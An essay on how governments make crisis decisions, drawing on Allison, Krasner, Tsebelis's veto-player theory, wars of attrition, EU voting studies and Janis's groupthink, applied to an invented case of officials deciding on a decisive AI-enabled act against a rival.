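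Krasner thinks the most important decision of the Cuban missile crisis was to reject inaction and diplomacy. Allison lists the pressures on Kennedy, including the election, his standing with allies and a fear of impeachment. Krasner replies that another president could have accepted those consequences, so the choice reflected Kennedy's values as well as his office. He also notes that on 27 October, after a U-2 was shot down, Kennedy overruled his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft missile site. Robert Kennedy later said that if six of the fourteen people involved had been president, the world might have been blown up, which fits Krasner's view better than Allison's.

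Krasner adds that Model III is dangerous for democracy, because voters cannot hold a president responsible for what a bureaucratic machine does. This implication is unwelcome, but it isn't evidence against the model.

Defenders of Model III can fairly reply that choosing one's advisers doesn't make them agree. Kennedy had appointed both McNamara and McCone, and they disagreed about whether to bomb Cuba. Krasner concedes that a president who is short of time may have to accept the options that departments present. He also finds Allison more convincing about how departments carry out decisions. Although Kennedy gave the crisis almost all his time, the Navy took the risk of forcing Soviet submarines to the surface during the blockade while he and his advisers did not know that any contact had taken place.

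The link between office and opinion is easier to attack. In 1992 the political scientist David Welch argued that the evidence for it was weak, and some officials in the missile crisis don't fit it. The secretary of defense opposed the air strike, and Acheson had no department to defend. Krasner adds that in 1966 and 1967 the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy in Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives. A supporter of Model III can explain each exception by the official's baggage, but a theory that can explain any stand this way cannot predict which one an official will take. Bendor and Hammond make a similar complaint about the model's many variables.

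Allison made one forecast, in August 1968, when he wrote that North Vietnam would surrender when effective power in Hanoi passed to other leaders, not when its existing leaders changed their minds. North Vietnam never surrendered, and its army took Saigon in 1975. He had named a condition but no date, so the outcome did not strictly refute him, which is a weakness of the forecast.

Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow revised *Essence of Decision* in 1999. Bernstein (2000) reviewed the new edition in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* and argued that it did not explain the crisis and left some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved. Allison had acknowledged in 1969 that fitting the three models together was difficult. He thought a proper synthesis would need a classification of decisions that showed which model suits each kind.

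*Models of Crisis Decision Making and the 1990–91 Gulf War* (Monten and Bennett, 2010) tried to supply part of that classification. It examined a case in which bureaucratic competition should have been fierce, since the Cold War had just ended and the services were fighting over shrinking budgets. President George H. W. Bush nevertheless dominated the main choices. He committed the country, with little consultation, to reversing Iraq's invasion of Kuwait when he could have settled for protecting Saudi Arabia. Bureaucratic bargaining better explained how lower officials drew up options, and it returned in the budget debates after the war. Much of what the services did during the war came from their cultures, their shared ideas about what a good air force or marine corps does.

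Monten and Bennett studied one war under one president, so their findings may not hold for a less experienced or less interested leader. The findings still make Krasner's and Allison's positions easier to reconcile, because a president can control the choice while departments shape the options beforehand and the details afterwards.

### What officials tell the president

Robert Schub's 2022 study tests the effect of an official's office across 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations when a president and his advisers considered using force. He divided 382 documents, all memos to presidents or records of meetings they attended, into 5,404 statements by 176 speakers.

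Schub first compared the policies that civilian officials at the State Department and the Defense Department recommended. Model III is usually read to mean that officials' opinions depend on their office, so the diplomats should have been more peaceful. In nearly half the cases, the departments did not differ meaningfully. Defense took the more aggressive position in 30 percent and State in 25 percent, a gap that chance could easily produce. With so few crises, the test might miss a small effect, but it should have detected a strong one.

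An official's position had more effect on what they talked about. Schub labeled 475 passages by hand as mainly military, such as the size and location of an enemy's forces, or mainly political, such as the enemy's resolve or domestic divisions. A second coder agreed on 82 percent of them. A computer program learned from these labels, matched them about 88 percent of the time in tests, and then sorted the remaining passages. State Department officials talked significantly more about political matters than officials from other agencies in the same crisis, although a cruder yes-or-no version of the measure gave weaker results.

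Diplomats also sounded less certain than officials from other agencies. Words such as "possibility" and "approximately" made up 5.6 percent of what diplomats said, compared with 5.0 percent for the others. The gap was small, but it widened when diplomats discussed politics and defense officials discussed military matters. Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defense officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the island. A senior State Department official warned that nobody knew which side the troops outside the capital would support.

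Schub's results suggest that an official's post shapes what the official knows, rather than which policy the official supports. In 1969, for example, Nixon's secretary of defense approved of bombing Cambodia, while his secretary of state opposed it. In 1972, the secretary of state accepted the use of B-52 bombers against industrial targets in Hanoi and Haiphong, and the secretary of defense did not. Schub suggests that changes like this may come from what each official has learned, but he did not test that explanation.

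In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) asked whether advisers' own dispositions affect presidents' decisions. They used machine learning to estimate how hawkish, or ready to favor force, 1,134 Cold War officials were, and matched the estimates to 2,685 deliberations between presidents and advisers from 1947 to 1988. The more hawks dominated a debate, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after controlling for the president's own disposition.

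This is evidence against a strong version of Krasner's argument, in which advisers merely reflect the president who chose them. It does not rule out a subtler version, in which a president already leaning toward force in a particular crisis invites more hawks to the meeting, because a measure of his general disposition would not detect that. Kertzer extended the work in a 2026 talk, *Advisers in Foreign Policy*, which drew on nearly 700,000 pages of National Security Council records. He again reported that hawks and doves give systematically different advice.

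Neither study shows whether the president benefits from hearing everyone. *Bureaucracies at War* (Jost 2024) examines that question using data from many countries and detailed cases from China, India, Pakistan and the United States. An earlier summary of the research, *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis*, covers 1946 to 2015 and distinguishes governments by how well their agencies can search for information and how freely those agencies share it with one another. Leaders who include their bureaucracies in decisions tend to do better in crises.

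One of Jost's cases is Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru's decision to set up military outposts in territory that China also claimed. Nehru thought China was unlikely to retaliate, but it attacked in October 1962. Jost argues that some leaders keep their officials at a distance because the institutions that give a leader the best information also give officials the means to punish him. Governments that trust their officials may differ in other ways too, so their institutions may not explain all of their better results.

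### When a disagreement becomes a split

These studies suggest, though none of them makes this prediction, that a decision about a decisive AI-enabled act is most likely to split when agencies hold different information and the leader has not committed to a course. A committed leader here is one who has chosen a course, has told the agencies and is checking what they do.

Different information can produce opposite recommendations even among officials who want exactly the same thing. Suppose that everyone in the invented case agrees that halting the rival's program without retaliation would be worth 10 points, and that an attempt followed by retaliation would cost 20. If *p* is the chance of avoiding retaliation, the expected value of acting is

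10p − 20(1 − p),

which is positive only if *p* is above two thirds. The defense department has seen the model work in tests and puts *p* at 0.8, so acting is worth 4 points. The diplomats know how angry the rival's leaders are and put it at 0.5, so acting is worth −5. If they shared everything they knew, they might settle on 0.6 and agree not to act, since the value would be −2. The numbers are invented, and officials with different values could still disagree after sharing everything.

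This disagreement splits the decision only when the departments start acting on their own views. They can do this easily because each has routine work that continues while the president thinks. The diplomats answer the rival's questions every day, and the defense department can prepare the model without an order to use it. Krasner writes that when the president is not paying attention, agencies may start policies that suit their own needs, and the government's behavior looks confused or even contradictory.

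A committed president reduces the danger. Once he has chosen, officials have less to gain from preparing a rival policy and more to fear if they are caught doing so. He can name one department to lead and require the diplomats' messages to match the military preparations. Monten and Bennett add that during a crisis few officials dare to leak against the president's wishes or build an opposing coalition in Congress. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Clark, Dolan and Jost, 2025) likewise ties officials' influence to how centralized decisions are and how leaders select officials.

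But a president's commitment can't make up for information he never received. George W. Bush was committed to the 2003 Iraq war, and according to Schub, his government had limited the State Department's part in the preparations. When coalition forces reached Basra, Bush reportedly asked why the residents were not cheering. Commitment also doesn't give a president control over every detail, as the Navy's treatment of the Soviet submarines showed.

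The missile crisis also shows that an uncommitted president does not guarantee a split. For four days Kennedy's advisers disagreed sharply, yet their departments did not pursue contradictory policies toward Moscow. Secrecy probably helped, because most officials did not know about the crisis and so could not act on it. In the invented case, the security staff, the testers and several agencies would already know about the model, and it might be much harder to keep them all waiting for a decision.

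Historians could test the prediction by counting how often agencies took contradictory actions in past crises. They would compare actions before and after a president gave a clear order, and crises where agencies shared their intelligence with crises where they did not. The prediction would be wrong if contradictory actions were just as common after the order, or among agencies that had read the same reports. Historians would have to count what agencies did, since officials can argue for weeks without their agencies taking contradictory actions.

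## How does adding people who must agree change what can be done, and when?

*Veto players* are the people or bodies who must agree before the status quo can change, as distinct from officials who can influence a decision but not stop it. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the term to compare political systems ranging from the American presidency to European coalition governments. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he argued that the potential for change falls as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as each one becomes more united internally.

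Tsebelis's theory is about how far the status quo can move. It doesn't predict how long the players will take to move it, so applying it to the speed of decisions requires further assumptions about time.

### How far the status quo can move

Possible outcomes can be placed on a line that measures the gap between a country and its rival in AI. Zero is today's gap, positive numbers mean the rival falls further behind, and negative numbers mean it gains ground. Each player has an *ideal point* on the line and prefers outcomes closer to it. If the status quo is at *s* and a player's ideal point *x* is above it, the player accepts anything between *s* and 2*x* − *s*, because 2*x* − *s* is as far above *x* as *s* is below it.

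Suppose, for now, that each party in the invented case has a veto. The positions below are made up.

| Player | Ideal point | Accepts when s = 0 | Accepts when s = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats | 2 | 0 to 4 | −3 to 7 |
| President | 5 | 0 to 10 | −3 to 13 |
| Defense department | 9 | 0 to 18 | −3 to 21 |
| Intelligence agency | 7 | 0 to 14 | −3 to 17 |
| Treasury | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | −3 to 4 |
| Company board | −1 | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 |

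The *winset* is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If only the diplomats, the president and the defense department have vetoes and the status quo is 0, the winset is everything between 0 and 4. The diplomats set the upper limit because they want the smallest change.

Giving the intelligence agency a veto makes no difference, since the agency accepts everything the diplomats accept. Adding the treasury, which fears retaliation, cuts the winset to the outcomes between 0 and 1. Adding the board leaves no outcome that everyone accepts. The board thinks a wide gap between the two countries is dangerous and would like the rival slightly closer, so it rejects every move the others want.

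The intelligence agency illustrates what Tsebelis calls the *absorption rule*. Under this rule, adding a player whose ideal point lies inside the *unanimity core* never shrinks the winset, wherever the status quo is. The unanimity core, or Pareto set, is the set of outcomes that nobody can change without making at least one player worse off. For the original three players, it runs from 2 to 9. If the status quo is 0 and the proposal is 3, the midpoint is 1.5, and every player whose ideal point is above 1.5 prefers the proposal. The players at 2 and 9 are both above the midpoint, so anyone between them is too. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), Tsebelis proves the rule for any number of issues by drawing a plane through the midpoint.

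Many veto players are committees, and a committee that votes by majority is easier to satisfy than one in which every member has a veto. Suppose the board has five directors with ideal points at −1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and the status quo is 0. If all five must agree, no change can pass. If four must agree, the board can accept anything up to 4, and if a simple majority of three is enough, it can accept anything up to 6.

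Absences can make a voting rule stricter. Tsebelis points out that when a body needs a majority of all its members and a third of them are away, three quarters of those present must agree. Secrecy could do the same to a company's board. If only the directors at −1, 3 and 5 are cleared to hear about the model, and the rules require three votes out of five, each of them has a veto and the proposal fails.

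### Who writes the proposal

A winset usually contains many outcomes, and the player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, whom Tsebelis calls the *agenda setter*, can choose among them. With the original three players, the diplomats can get their ideal of 2 if they write the proposal. If the defense department writes the proposal, it will ask for slightly less than 4, the most that the diplomats will accept.

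Once the treasury has a veto, it matters much less who makes the proposal. The treasury would propose 0.5 and the defense department slightly less than 1. Tsebelis concludes that control of the agenda loses value as fewer outcomes can replace the status quo, and has none when no change is possible.

### When inaction gets worse

Tsebelis usually compares proposals with the status quo, but in a footnote to his 2002 book *Veto Players* he says "winset of the default outcome" would be more exact, meaning the set of proposals that could defeat whatever happens without an agreement. The difference matters when the situation changes during negotiations. If a rival is about to catch up, refusing a proposal no longer preserves today's lead.

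Suppose inaction would now lead to −3, but nobody's goals have changed. The original three players then accept anything up to 7, compared with 4 before. Even the board, which blocked every increase in the gap when the default was 0, accepts outcomes up to 1.

This could delay agreement until the lead has almost run out. Suppose the default falls steadily from 0 on day 0 to −3 on day 180, and the board compares each proposal with the gap on that day. It will not accept any outcome above 0 until after day 120, which leaves at most 60 days for the approvals and the operation.

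A board that looked ahead could agree on the first day, because it would already know that permanent inaction leads to −3. But a refusal on day 20 doesn't make inaction permanent, since the parties can meet again on day 21. Only a refusal near the end leads almost directly to −3.

A late agreement may also be more extreme. If the defense department controls the agenda, it can get almost 4 at the start and almost 7 at the end, so it has a reason to wait and to exaggerate how bad inaction would be. These are inferences from the spatial model, and Tsebelis does not discuss AI in these works. Historians could test them by checking whether players in past crises accepted proposals they had rejected earlier, and whether the change followed worse news about inaction or new information about the proposal.

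### From distance to days

In a book published before his 2000 article, Tsebelis and Jeannette Money studied legislatures whose members prefer a deal today to the same deal tomorrow. Britain's House of Lords, for example, could not veto some bills but could sometimes kill them by delaying them until an election. Tsebelis says that the article's simpler framework cannot account for this because it ignores impatience. Three other models show how requiring agreement can use up time.

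The simplest is a queue. Eight sign-offs of 10 days each take 80 days in sequence, or 44 percent of a 180-day lead, and only 10 in parallel. But a parallel review is as slow as its slowest reviewer. Suppose each party averages 10 days, and the chance that it finishes on any given day doesn't depend on how long it has already taken. The slowest of the eight will then take, on average,

10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8) ≈ 27 days.

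Reviewers can also say no. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), compared organizations in which every reviewer must approve a project with organizations in which any one reviewer can approve it alone. They called the first kind a hierarchy and the second a polyarchy. If eight reviewers judge independently and each would approve a good project with probability 0.9, the chance that all eight approve it is

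0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

If eight reviewers must all approve a project, and each approves a good one nine times out of ten, more than half of good projects are rejected. Requiring every reviewer to agree also protects against bad projects. If each reviewer would approve a bad project with probability 0.5, all eight approve it only 0.4 percent of the time. In a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, the same reviewers would let it through more than 99 percent of the time.

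As with the Polaris teams, these figures assume independence, in this case that the officials decide independently. Eight officials who have read the same intelligence report will tend to agree, so both good and bad projects are more likely to pass.

Refusals can cause delay as well as failure. Suppose that a refusal sends the plan back to the start, that each reviewer takes 10 days, and that reviewers judge the plan afresh and independently in each round. Eight reviewers working in sequence would take an average of 132 days to approve a good plan. Working in parallel, they would take about 23 days, because each round lasts 10 days and succeeds 43 percent of the time. Whether reviewers work in sequence or in parallel could therefore matter more than how many there are.

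The third model, the *war of attrition*, describes people who would all gain from an agreement but still wait. Two parties each pay a cost *c* for every day that passes. As soon as one gives way, the other receives a prize *v*, the difference between getting one's own terms and accepting the other side's. Each party will wait only if the daily chance that the other gives way, multiplied by the prize, is worth the daily cost. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both follow the same strategy, that chance is *c*/*v*. Since either party may give way first, the first concession takes an average of

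v / (2c) days.

If the prize is worth 120 days of waiting, the first concession takes 60 days on average, and there is a 5 percent chance that nobody has given way by day 180. If the prize is worth 360 days, the average is 180 days and the chance is 37 percent. The formula assumes no deadline. A real deadline would change how each side behaves, so these figures are only a rough guide to a decision with a limited lead.

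In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen use a war of attrition to explain why governments often let debt and inflation grow for years although everyone agrees that the situation can't last. In their model, two groups want to end the crisis, but the one that gives in first will pay the larger share of the new taxes. Neither group knows how much the delay is hurting the other, so each waits. The group that suffers more eventually gives in. If the two groups had to split the taxes equally, neither would gain from waiting and they would settle at once.

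Agencies could get stuck in the same way over a decisive AI-enabled act. The treasury and the defense department might both prefer acting to waiting, but each might hold out for the other to pay the cost of retaliation from its budget. The winset would contain an agreement from the first day, yet they could still spend the whole lead arguing about the terms. A president could shorten the dispute by dividing the costs before asking for a decision, because that division is what the agencies would be arguing about.

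### What studies of real legislation found

Tsebelis tested his theory on laws, not military decisions. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), he predicted that governments whose parties were ideologically far apart would pass fewer significant laws, and he found this pattern in labor law. According to Ganghof's *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003), the most divided governments passed about one labor law fewer than single-party governments. But Ganghof notes that this result depends heavily on four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of them lasted a very long time and so had longer to pass laws. Without the four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

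*Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2010) also supports the theory. It examined unemployment insurance and job protection in 20 industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000, and found that a minister's party affected reforms only when the veto players were relatively close together. Neither this study nor the earlier one measures how long decisions took.

The best evidence on timing comes from the European Union (EU). The European Commission proposes laws, and the Council of Ministers, which represents the member states, decides on them. Depending on the subject, the Council needs either unanimity or a *qualified majority*, a weighted vote with a threshold well above half. Researchers can therefore compare how long decisions take under each rule.

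Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, analyzed 5,183 European Commission proposals from 1984 to 1994. The median proposal took 156 days. After controlling for policy area, type of law and year, they found that proposals needing unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long as those needing a majority. A formal role for the European Parliament added 286 percent to the time. One proposal on tax exemptions waited 3,626 days, almost ten years.

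Schulz and König acknowledge that their spatial model is static and that linking it to speed is a conjecture. They reason that when a holdout blocks a decision, the others offer it favors or concessions on another issue, and this bargaining takes time. Their comparison also isn't an experiment, and broad policy categories can't fully separate the effect of the rule from the difficulty of the subject, because governments probably keep unanimity for the subjects on which they trust each other least.

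Another study, *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub 1999), found that new member countries did not measurably slow European Community decisions, even where each gained a veto. This was true both when Greece joined in 1981 and when Spain and Portugal joined in 1986. The study looked only at directives, which are laws that set a goal and leave each country to decide how to reach it. From 1974 to 1979, directives subject to majority voting took 74 percent less time than those that needed unanimity.

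Golub found a much larger change after Margaret Thatcher became British prime minister in 1979 and began a long fight over Britain's payments. Delays rose by 38 percent under unanimity and by 362 percent under majority voting, which left majority voting only 13 percent faster than unanimity. His measure separates proposals made before 1979 from later ones, so it could also reflect other changes from around that time. But it fits the idea that one hostile player can matter more than several agreeable ones. Golub suggests that new members did not slow decisions because they had to show support for existing EU law before they could join. In Tsebelis's terms, the existing members may have absorbed them.

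König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, measured the distance between governments more directly, using party manifestos to estimate their positions. Across almost 9,500 proposals from 1984 to 1999, the Council took longer the further apart the governments were, and majority voting again made decisions faster.

There is little reason to trust the exact multiples. Golub (2007) argued that all four earlier studies using this kind of statistical analysis had serious flaws that made their conclusions unreliable. In his corrected model, majority voting still increased speed for the most important types of legislation. Enlargement also increased speed, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more veto players mean more delay.

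The evidence suggests that the voting rule and how far apart the decision-makers' preferences are matter more than how many people must agree. But this evidence comes from legislators who could spend years on a tax directive without a rival catching up. It is not known whether a government with a 180-day lead over a rival would show the same pattern.

### Who has a veto, and what do they want?

It is also hard to predict who will use a veto from the number of members who have one. All 27 EU members can veto decisions that require unanimity, but Euronews (2026) found that Hungary had used 21 vetoes and Poland 7, while Greece, the Netherlands and Austria had used 2 each.

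Ganghof identifies three problems: deciding who the real veto players are, measuring what they want, and deciding whether one veto is equivalent to another. If researchers can settle these questions after seeing the result, they can nearly always make the theory fit. For example, the British government, normally counted as a single veto player, made large concessions on pension reform. One scholar explained the concessions by splitting the government into several players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may instead have learned more about the costs of their plan.

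Learning is a particular problem for predictions about AI, because a player's position on a policy depends on both what the player wants and what it believes the policy will do. After the United States cut tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts. Ganghof argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about which tax rates would serve their goals. A failed test of the AI model could likewise move the defense department's position from 9 to 1 overnight, even if its view of the rival stayed the same.

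Ganghof also doubts that Tsebelis's labor-law test could have refuted the theory. Tsebelis relied mainly on experts' rough placement of parties on a left-right scale, so he could have blamed the scale if the expected relationship had not appeared. Ganghof thinks the theory may be better seen as a coherent framework that becomes testable only when someone adds claims about what the players want. Anyone who uses it to forecast a decision about AI should therefore write down the players and their positions beforehand.

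Ganghof's most useful correction is that players may reject an outcome they prefer to the status quo. An opposition party, for example, may like a bill but vote against it because the government would get the credit. Ganghof describes this with a *sacrifice ratio*, which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a player will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of 1, meaning that a player will accept any improvement, however small.

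A lower ratio can turn a supporter of action into an obstacle. The defense department's ideal is 9 and the status quo is 0. With a ratio of 0.6, the department accepts only outcomes within 5.4 points of its ideal, which means at least 3.6. The diplomats still accept nothing above 4, so the winset shrinks from 0–4 to 3.6–4. With a ratio of 0.5, the department demands at least 4.5 and no agreement is possible. A defense secretary might take this position because he fears blame for a weak operation that provokes the rival without stopping it.

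People might also be able to agree on more than the theory predicts. Tsebelis rules out side payments and assumes that players care equally about every issue. If the diplomats cared mostly about consulting allies and the defense department mostly about the size of the operation, each could give way on the other's issue. They might then agree on a package that seems impossible when their positions are placed on a single line.

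### When the president can order force alone

Treating all the parties as veto players was a simplification. Tsebelis counts the bodies that the constitution names and the parties that sustain a government. He leaves out influential ministers and army officers because only some political systems give them a veto. He also says that an American president is weak in lawmaking, where Congress writes the bill, but has considerable power over foreign policy and the armed forces.

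If a president may legally order an act of force alone, the government has one formal veto player. The president can then choose 5 on the line, whatever the diplomats and the treasury prefer. Tsebelis's theory holds that many veto players with distant preferences prevent large changes, but it doesn't predict that a president who can act alone will do so, since a cautious one might leave everything at 0.

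In the invented case, the company's chief executive and board are two more formal veto players, as long as the government cannot compel the company to cooperate. They lose their vetoes once the government has a working copy of the model, so a board that wanted limits on the model's use would need to obtain them before the transfer.

The other five parties have no formal veto, since the people above them can overrule or dismiss them. Their power depends on how long it would take to replace or work around them.

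Suppose only a few members of the security staff can run the model safely, and training replacements would take 90 days. If they refuse on day 30 of a 180-day lead, the government loses 90 of its remaining 150 days. If they refuse on day 120, only 60 days remain, so they stop the act unless an AI system can do their work. It is therefore reasonable to count someone as a veto player when getting around them would take longer than the remaining lead. This test is an extension of Tsebelis's theory.

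The treasury's position is weaker because a president can go ahead without its preparations, though the country would then be less ready for retaliation. The treasury's best chance of influence is to persuade the president that the harm from retaliation would be too great, which returns the decision to the bargaining that Allison described.

A president in a hurry could drop the five informal sign-offs and keep only the three formal ones. With the earlier probabilities, the chance of passing would rise from 43 to 73 percent for a good plan and from 0.4 to 12.5 percent, about thirty times as high, for a bad one. If the president decided alone, a good plan would have a 90 percent chance and a bad plan 50 percent. The real probabilities are unknown, but removing any reviewer makes both good and bad plans more likely to pass.

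Even a formal veto may not last if its holder blocks something that others badly want. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that parliamentary and semi-presidential democracies were more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions unless the groups controlling those institutions stayed closely aligned. Such reforms are probably too slow when an organization's lead is only months long, but changing the procedure can be quick. When President François Mitterrand of France refused to sign a set of government ordinances, the right-wing majority introduced the same measures as ordinary laws in parliament, where he had no veto.

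## When does a small group agree too soon?

*Groupthink* occurs when a cohesive group puts reaching agreement ahead of weighing the alternatives. The psychologist Irving Janis proposed the theory in 1971 and developed it in books published in 1972 and 1982. People who sense that everyone agrees may stop looking for objections, so groupthink is a reason to expect a hasty decision about a decisive AI-enabled act, whereas routines, bargaining and vetoes are mostly reasons to expect a slow one.

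### Janis's causal chain

Janis's chain begins with a cohesive group, whose members like each other or value belonging to it. He didn't think cohesion was enough by itself, so he added faults in how the group works: it has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a preferred answer, it has no methodical way of deciding, and its members think alike. He also included a stressful situation, such as an outside threat or a recent failure that has shaken the members' confidence.

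Under these conditions, members seek agreement to relieve the stress of deciding. Janis listed eight symptoms, in three groups:

- Members overestimate the group. They think it cannot fail, and they don't question its morality.
- They close their minds by explaining away warnings and stereotyping their opponents.
- They press for uniformity. They keep their doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and lean on anyone who dissents, and some become "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group.

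The symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides. It considers too few alternatives and objectives, ignores the risks of its favorite option and never reconsiders the alternatives it rejected. It also searches poorly for information, prefers information that supports its view and makes no plan for failure. These defects make a bad outcome more likely but not certain.

In the invented case, the president might open the first meeting by saying he wants to use the model. The diplomats hear nobody object, assume they alone have doubts, and keep quiet. The intelligence agency then leaves a worrying report out of its briefing because the matter seems closed.

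### The Bay of Pigs and the missile crisis

Janis's *Groupthink* starts from President Kennedy's question after the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, "How could we have been so stupid?" The CIA and the Joint Chiefs had brought Kennedy a plan, begun under President Eisenhower, to land Cuban exiles on the island and overthrow Castro. According to HSTalks, a publisher of recorded lectures, Kennedy's advisers met over the next three months and eventually approved a version of the plan. About 1,400 exiles landed, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

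Janis blamed the Bay of Pigs decision on the way the group worked rather than on stupidity, since the advisers included Rusk, McNamara and Robert Kennedy. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the invasion in memos but said little at the meetings. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him not to push any further, since the president had made up his mind. Nobody properly checked the escape route. If the landing failed, the exiles were to join guerrillas in the Escambray Mountains, but planners had moved the landing to a beach about 80 miles away, with swamps in between.

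Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs decision with ExComm's debate during the Cuban missile crisis eighteen months later. Many of the same men took part in both, so Janis attributed the difference to changes Kennedy had made in how they worked. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings, invited outside experts, split the advisers into groups that criticized each other's plans, and relied on his brother Robert and Theodore Sorensen to attack weak arguments.

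The contrast is less sharp than Janis made it. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley, who divided the missile crisis into two decisions. The advisers quickly agreed that they needed a tough military response, which McCauley classified as groupthink. They then argued carefully about what form it should take. A group can therefore agree too soon that it must act, even if it then debates carefully how to do so.

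A group agrees too soon when it settles on an option before weighing the alternatives, even if it then spends months on the details. Kennedy's advisers spent about three months on the Bay of Pigs, Janis's main example of premature agreement, and a little over four days on the blockade, his main example of careful thought.

In 1998 the organizational scholar Roderick Kramer reexamined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis did not have. He concluded that the wish to keep the group together mattered less than Janis had claimed, and that Kennedy and Johnson had judged their options mainly by the political consequences. Both especially wanted to avoid losses that would hurt their reputations. Kennedy had attacked the Republicans over Cuba during his campaign, and if he had canceled the invasion, angry exiles could have told the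 press that he had lost his nerve.

Kramer explains well why Kennedy wanted the invasion to go ahead, but not why Schlesinger kept quiet. The two accounts can both be true, because a president with strong political motives is likely to let his advisers see which answer he wants. They differ more on the remedy. If Kramer is right, franker advisers would have changed Kennedy's mind only by convincing him that the invasion would fail, since a failed invasion would hurt him more politically than a canceled one.

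### What the tests found

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested the last step, whether a defective process leads to a bad outcome. They scored presidential decisions in 19 crises since the Second World War for the seven defects. Outside experts rated how each crisis had affected American vital interests and international conflict. Crises in which the decisions had more defects tended to turn out worse on both measures.

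Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that their sources for the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, looked incomplete in the light of new evidence. They defended their work in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989). If scholars can dispute the score of the best-documented crisis, the other 18 scores are probably no more reliable.

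Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, examined the whole chain in ten cases. They used a Q-sort, in which a researcher ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a group, and compared the rankings with ideal patterns of groupthink and vigilance. They agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases, five of groupthink and two of vigilance. They also classified Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Germany as groupthink. But two other cases that Janis had suspected did not fit the groupthink pattern: President Ford's rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodia had seized, and President Carter's attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran.

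Tetlock and his colleagues then estimated the strength of each link. Faults in the group's structure and procedures strongly predicted the search for agreement, which predicted the symptoms, which predicted the defects. Cohesion and a stressful situation were only weakly linked to the search for agreement. But the rankings came from published histories, and historians who know a decision ended in disaster may notice more faults in the meetings before it.

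In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) re-examined the same 19 crises to find what preceded the defects in decision-making. They identified five conditions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure toward uniformity. Whether the members were similar or the group had recently failed did not matter. Janis called the last three conditions symptoms of groupthink, so the main new finding concerns leadership and procedure.

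Esser also reviewed eleven laboratory studies. In one, by Carrie Leana, groups decided in what order to lay off six employees. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, so observers could count how many facts members mentioned. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the one the leader had announced early. But their members privately agreed less with the group's choice than members of other groups did.

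The table combines the historical and laboratory evidence about Janis's conditions.

| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak link or none | Weak, mixed or no support in seven studies |
| Leader who promotes an answer | Linked to groupthink or defects | Four studies in support, one mixed |
| No methodical procedure | Linked to defects | Three studies in support, one without effect |
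| Little contact with outsiders | A good predictor for McCauley | One study, mixed |
| Similar members | A good predictor for McCauley, no link for Schafer and Crichlow | Not among the conditions that Esser reports as tested |
| Stress and time pressure | Little or no link | Threat led to worse decisions in some groups |

### Why the evidence for cohesion is weak

Janis considered cohesion the most important condition for agreeing too soon, but it has the weakest support of the conditions he proposed. A 1994 analysis that combined nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. Cohesion may have done some harm in large groups whose members were close because they liked each other rather than because they cared about the task.

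A supporter of Janis can object that laboratory cohesion is artificial, because telling students that their personalities match does not create the loyalty of people who have worked together for years. McCauley's historical cases are also limited. All eight involved cohesive groups, six of which showed groupthink, so he could not compare them with less cohesive groups.

Researchers also disagree about which groups are cohesive. The psychologist Bertram Raven studied the twelve men around President Nixon during the Watergate cover-up and concluded that they were loyal to Nixon but not close to each other. Janis replied that the real group was five men, who did get along. Ganghof's complaint about veto players applies here too, because a scholar who can redraw the group after seeing the result can nearly always make the case fit the theory.

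Loyalty to the leader may explain early agreement better than members' liking for each other does. In the Iran–Contra affair, when officials under President Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran, the Dutch scholar Paul 't Hart found that members showed "anticipatory compliance" by doing what they thought Reagan wanted. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (Raven, 1998) suggests instead that the groups around Kennedy and Nixon had a "runaway norm", a standard of behavior that kept escalating. This process doesn't require members to like each other either.

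### Agreement in ordinary groups

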